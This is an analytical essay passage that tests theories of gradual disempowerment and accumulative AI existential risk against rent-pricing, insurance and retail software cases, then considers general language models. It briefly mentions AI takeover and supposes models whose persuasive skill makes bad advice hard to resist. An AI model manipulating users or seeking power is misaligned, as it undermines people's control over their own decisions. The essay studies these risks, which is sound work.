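*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until an event they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On a small scale, the overlays similarly used up Zillow's margin before price growth slowed. But the damage stayed mostly within one company, whereas Kasirzadeh's scenario requires failures to spread from one part of society to another.

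Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes the risks worse and leave out people who organise, protest and change the rules. The response to RealPage supports this criticism, since journalists investigated, renters sued and two states passed laws. But landlords had used such software for well over a decade before a settlement restricted it.

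*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require AI systems that don't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. People who own capital would still receive income from it, and governments could tax what AI systems earn. A slow process would also give people time to respond, with help from AI. The cases fit the concern about concentrated power better than the concern that everyone loses control, because landlords gained from the higher rents and insurers gained from the refused care.

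*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people may be better off leaving decisions to AI that is competent and shares their aims. The case of the car-parts retailer, whose merchants' overrides cut its profits, probably supports this, at least for products with steady sales. But it matters whose aims the software serves, because it can do exactly what an insurer wants and still harm patients.

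The cases barely test the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* because each took place within a single industry that still depended on human workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that economic power will be used to influence rules, and RealPage's lawsuit against New York's rent-software law resembles this, but companies were suing regulators long before they had AI.

### From pricing software to general models

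Any adviser's errors add up when it repeats them across many clients. If a general model advises a million shops and recommends prices that are 1% too high, the errors will not cancel out just because the model is more intelligent than a rent program. The high approval rates in Anthropic's coding tool suggest that people accept advice from general models for the same reasons they accept it from simpler programs. Firms that profit when staff accept more advice also have the same motive to encourage this.

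The cases can't show how often advisory software causes harm, since most of them are known because they went wrong. Many other firms have presumably followed millions of recommendations and done well.

Rent-pricing software produces a number within a fairly narrow range, while a general language model can explain its advice, answer objections and adapt to the person it is talking to. These abilities could help users check good advice, but they could also make bad advice harder to resist. None of the cases is good evidence about a system that can predict how its user will react and plan many steps ahead.

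Totals are also harder to define when one system gives many kinds of advice. An analyst can add up overpayments on houses, but a shop owner might ask the same assistant about prices, staff and a dispute with a supplier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates how far individual conversations with Anthropic's Claude could weaken a person's control over their own decisions. It classes help with low-stakes or technical tasks as harmless, and handing over many decisions across different areas of life as severe. A request for one price would probably get the lowest rating, even if thousands of other shops received the same slightly wrong answer that day.

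General models could also make checking much cheaper. An insurer could use one to read every refused request, instead of a sample of 400, and compare results across doctors and months. But, as with AI-written code, a model that also advised on the refusals might miss its own mistakes.
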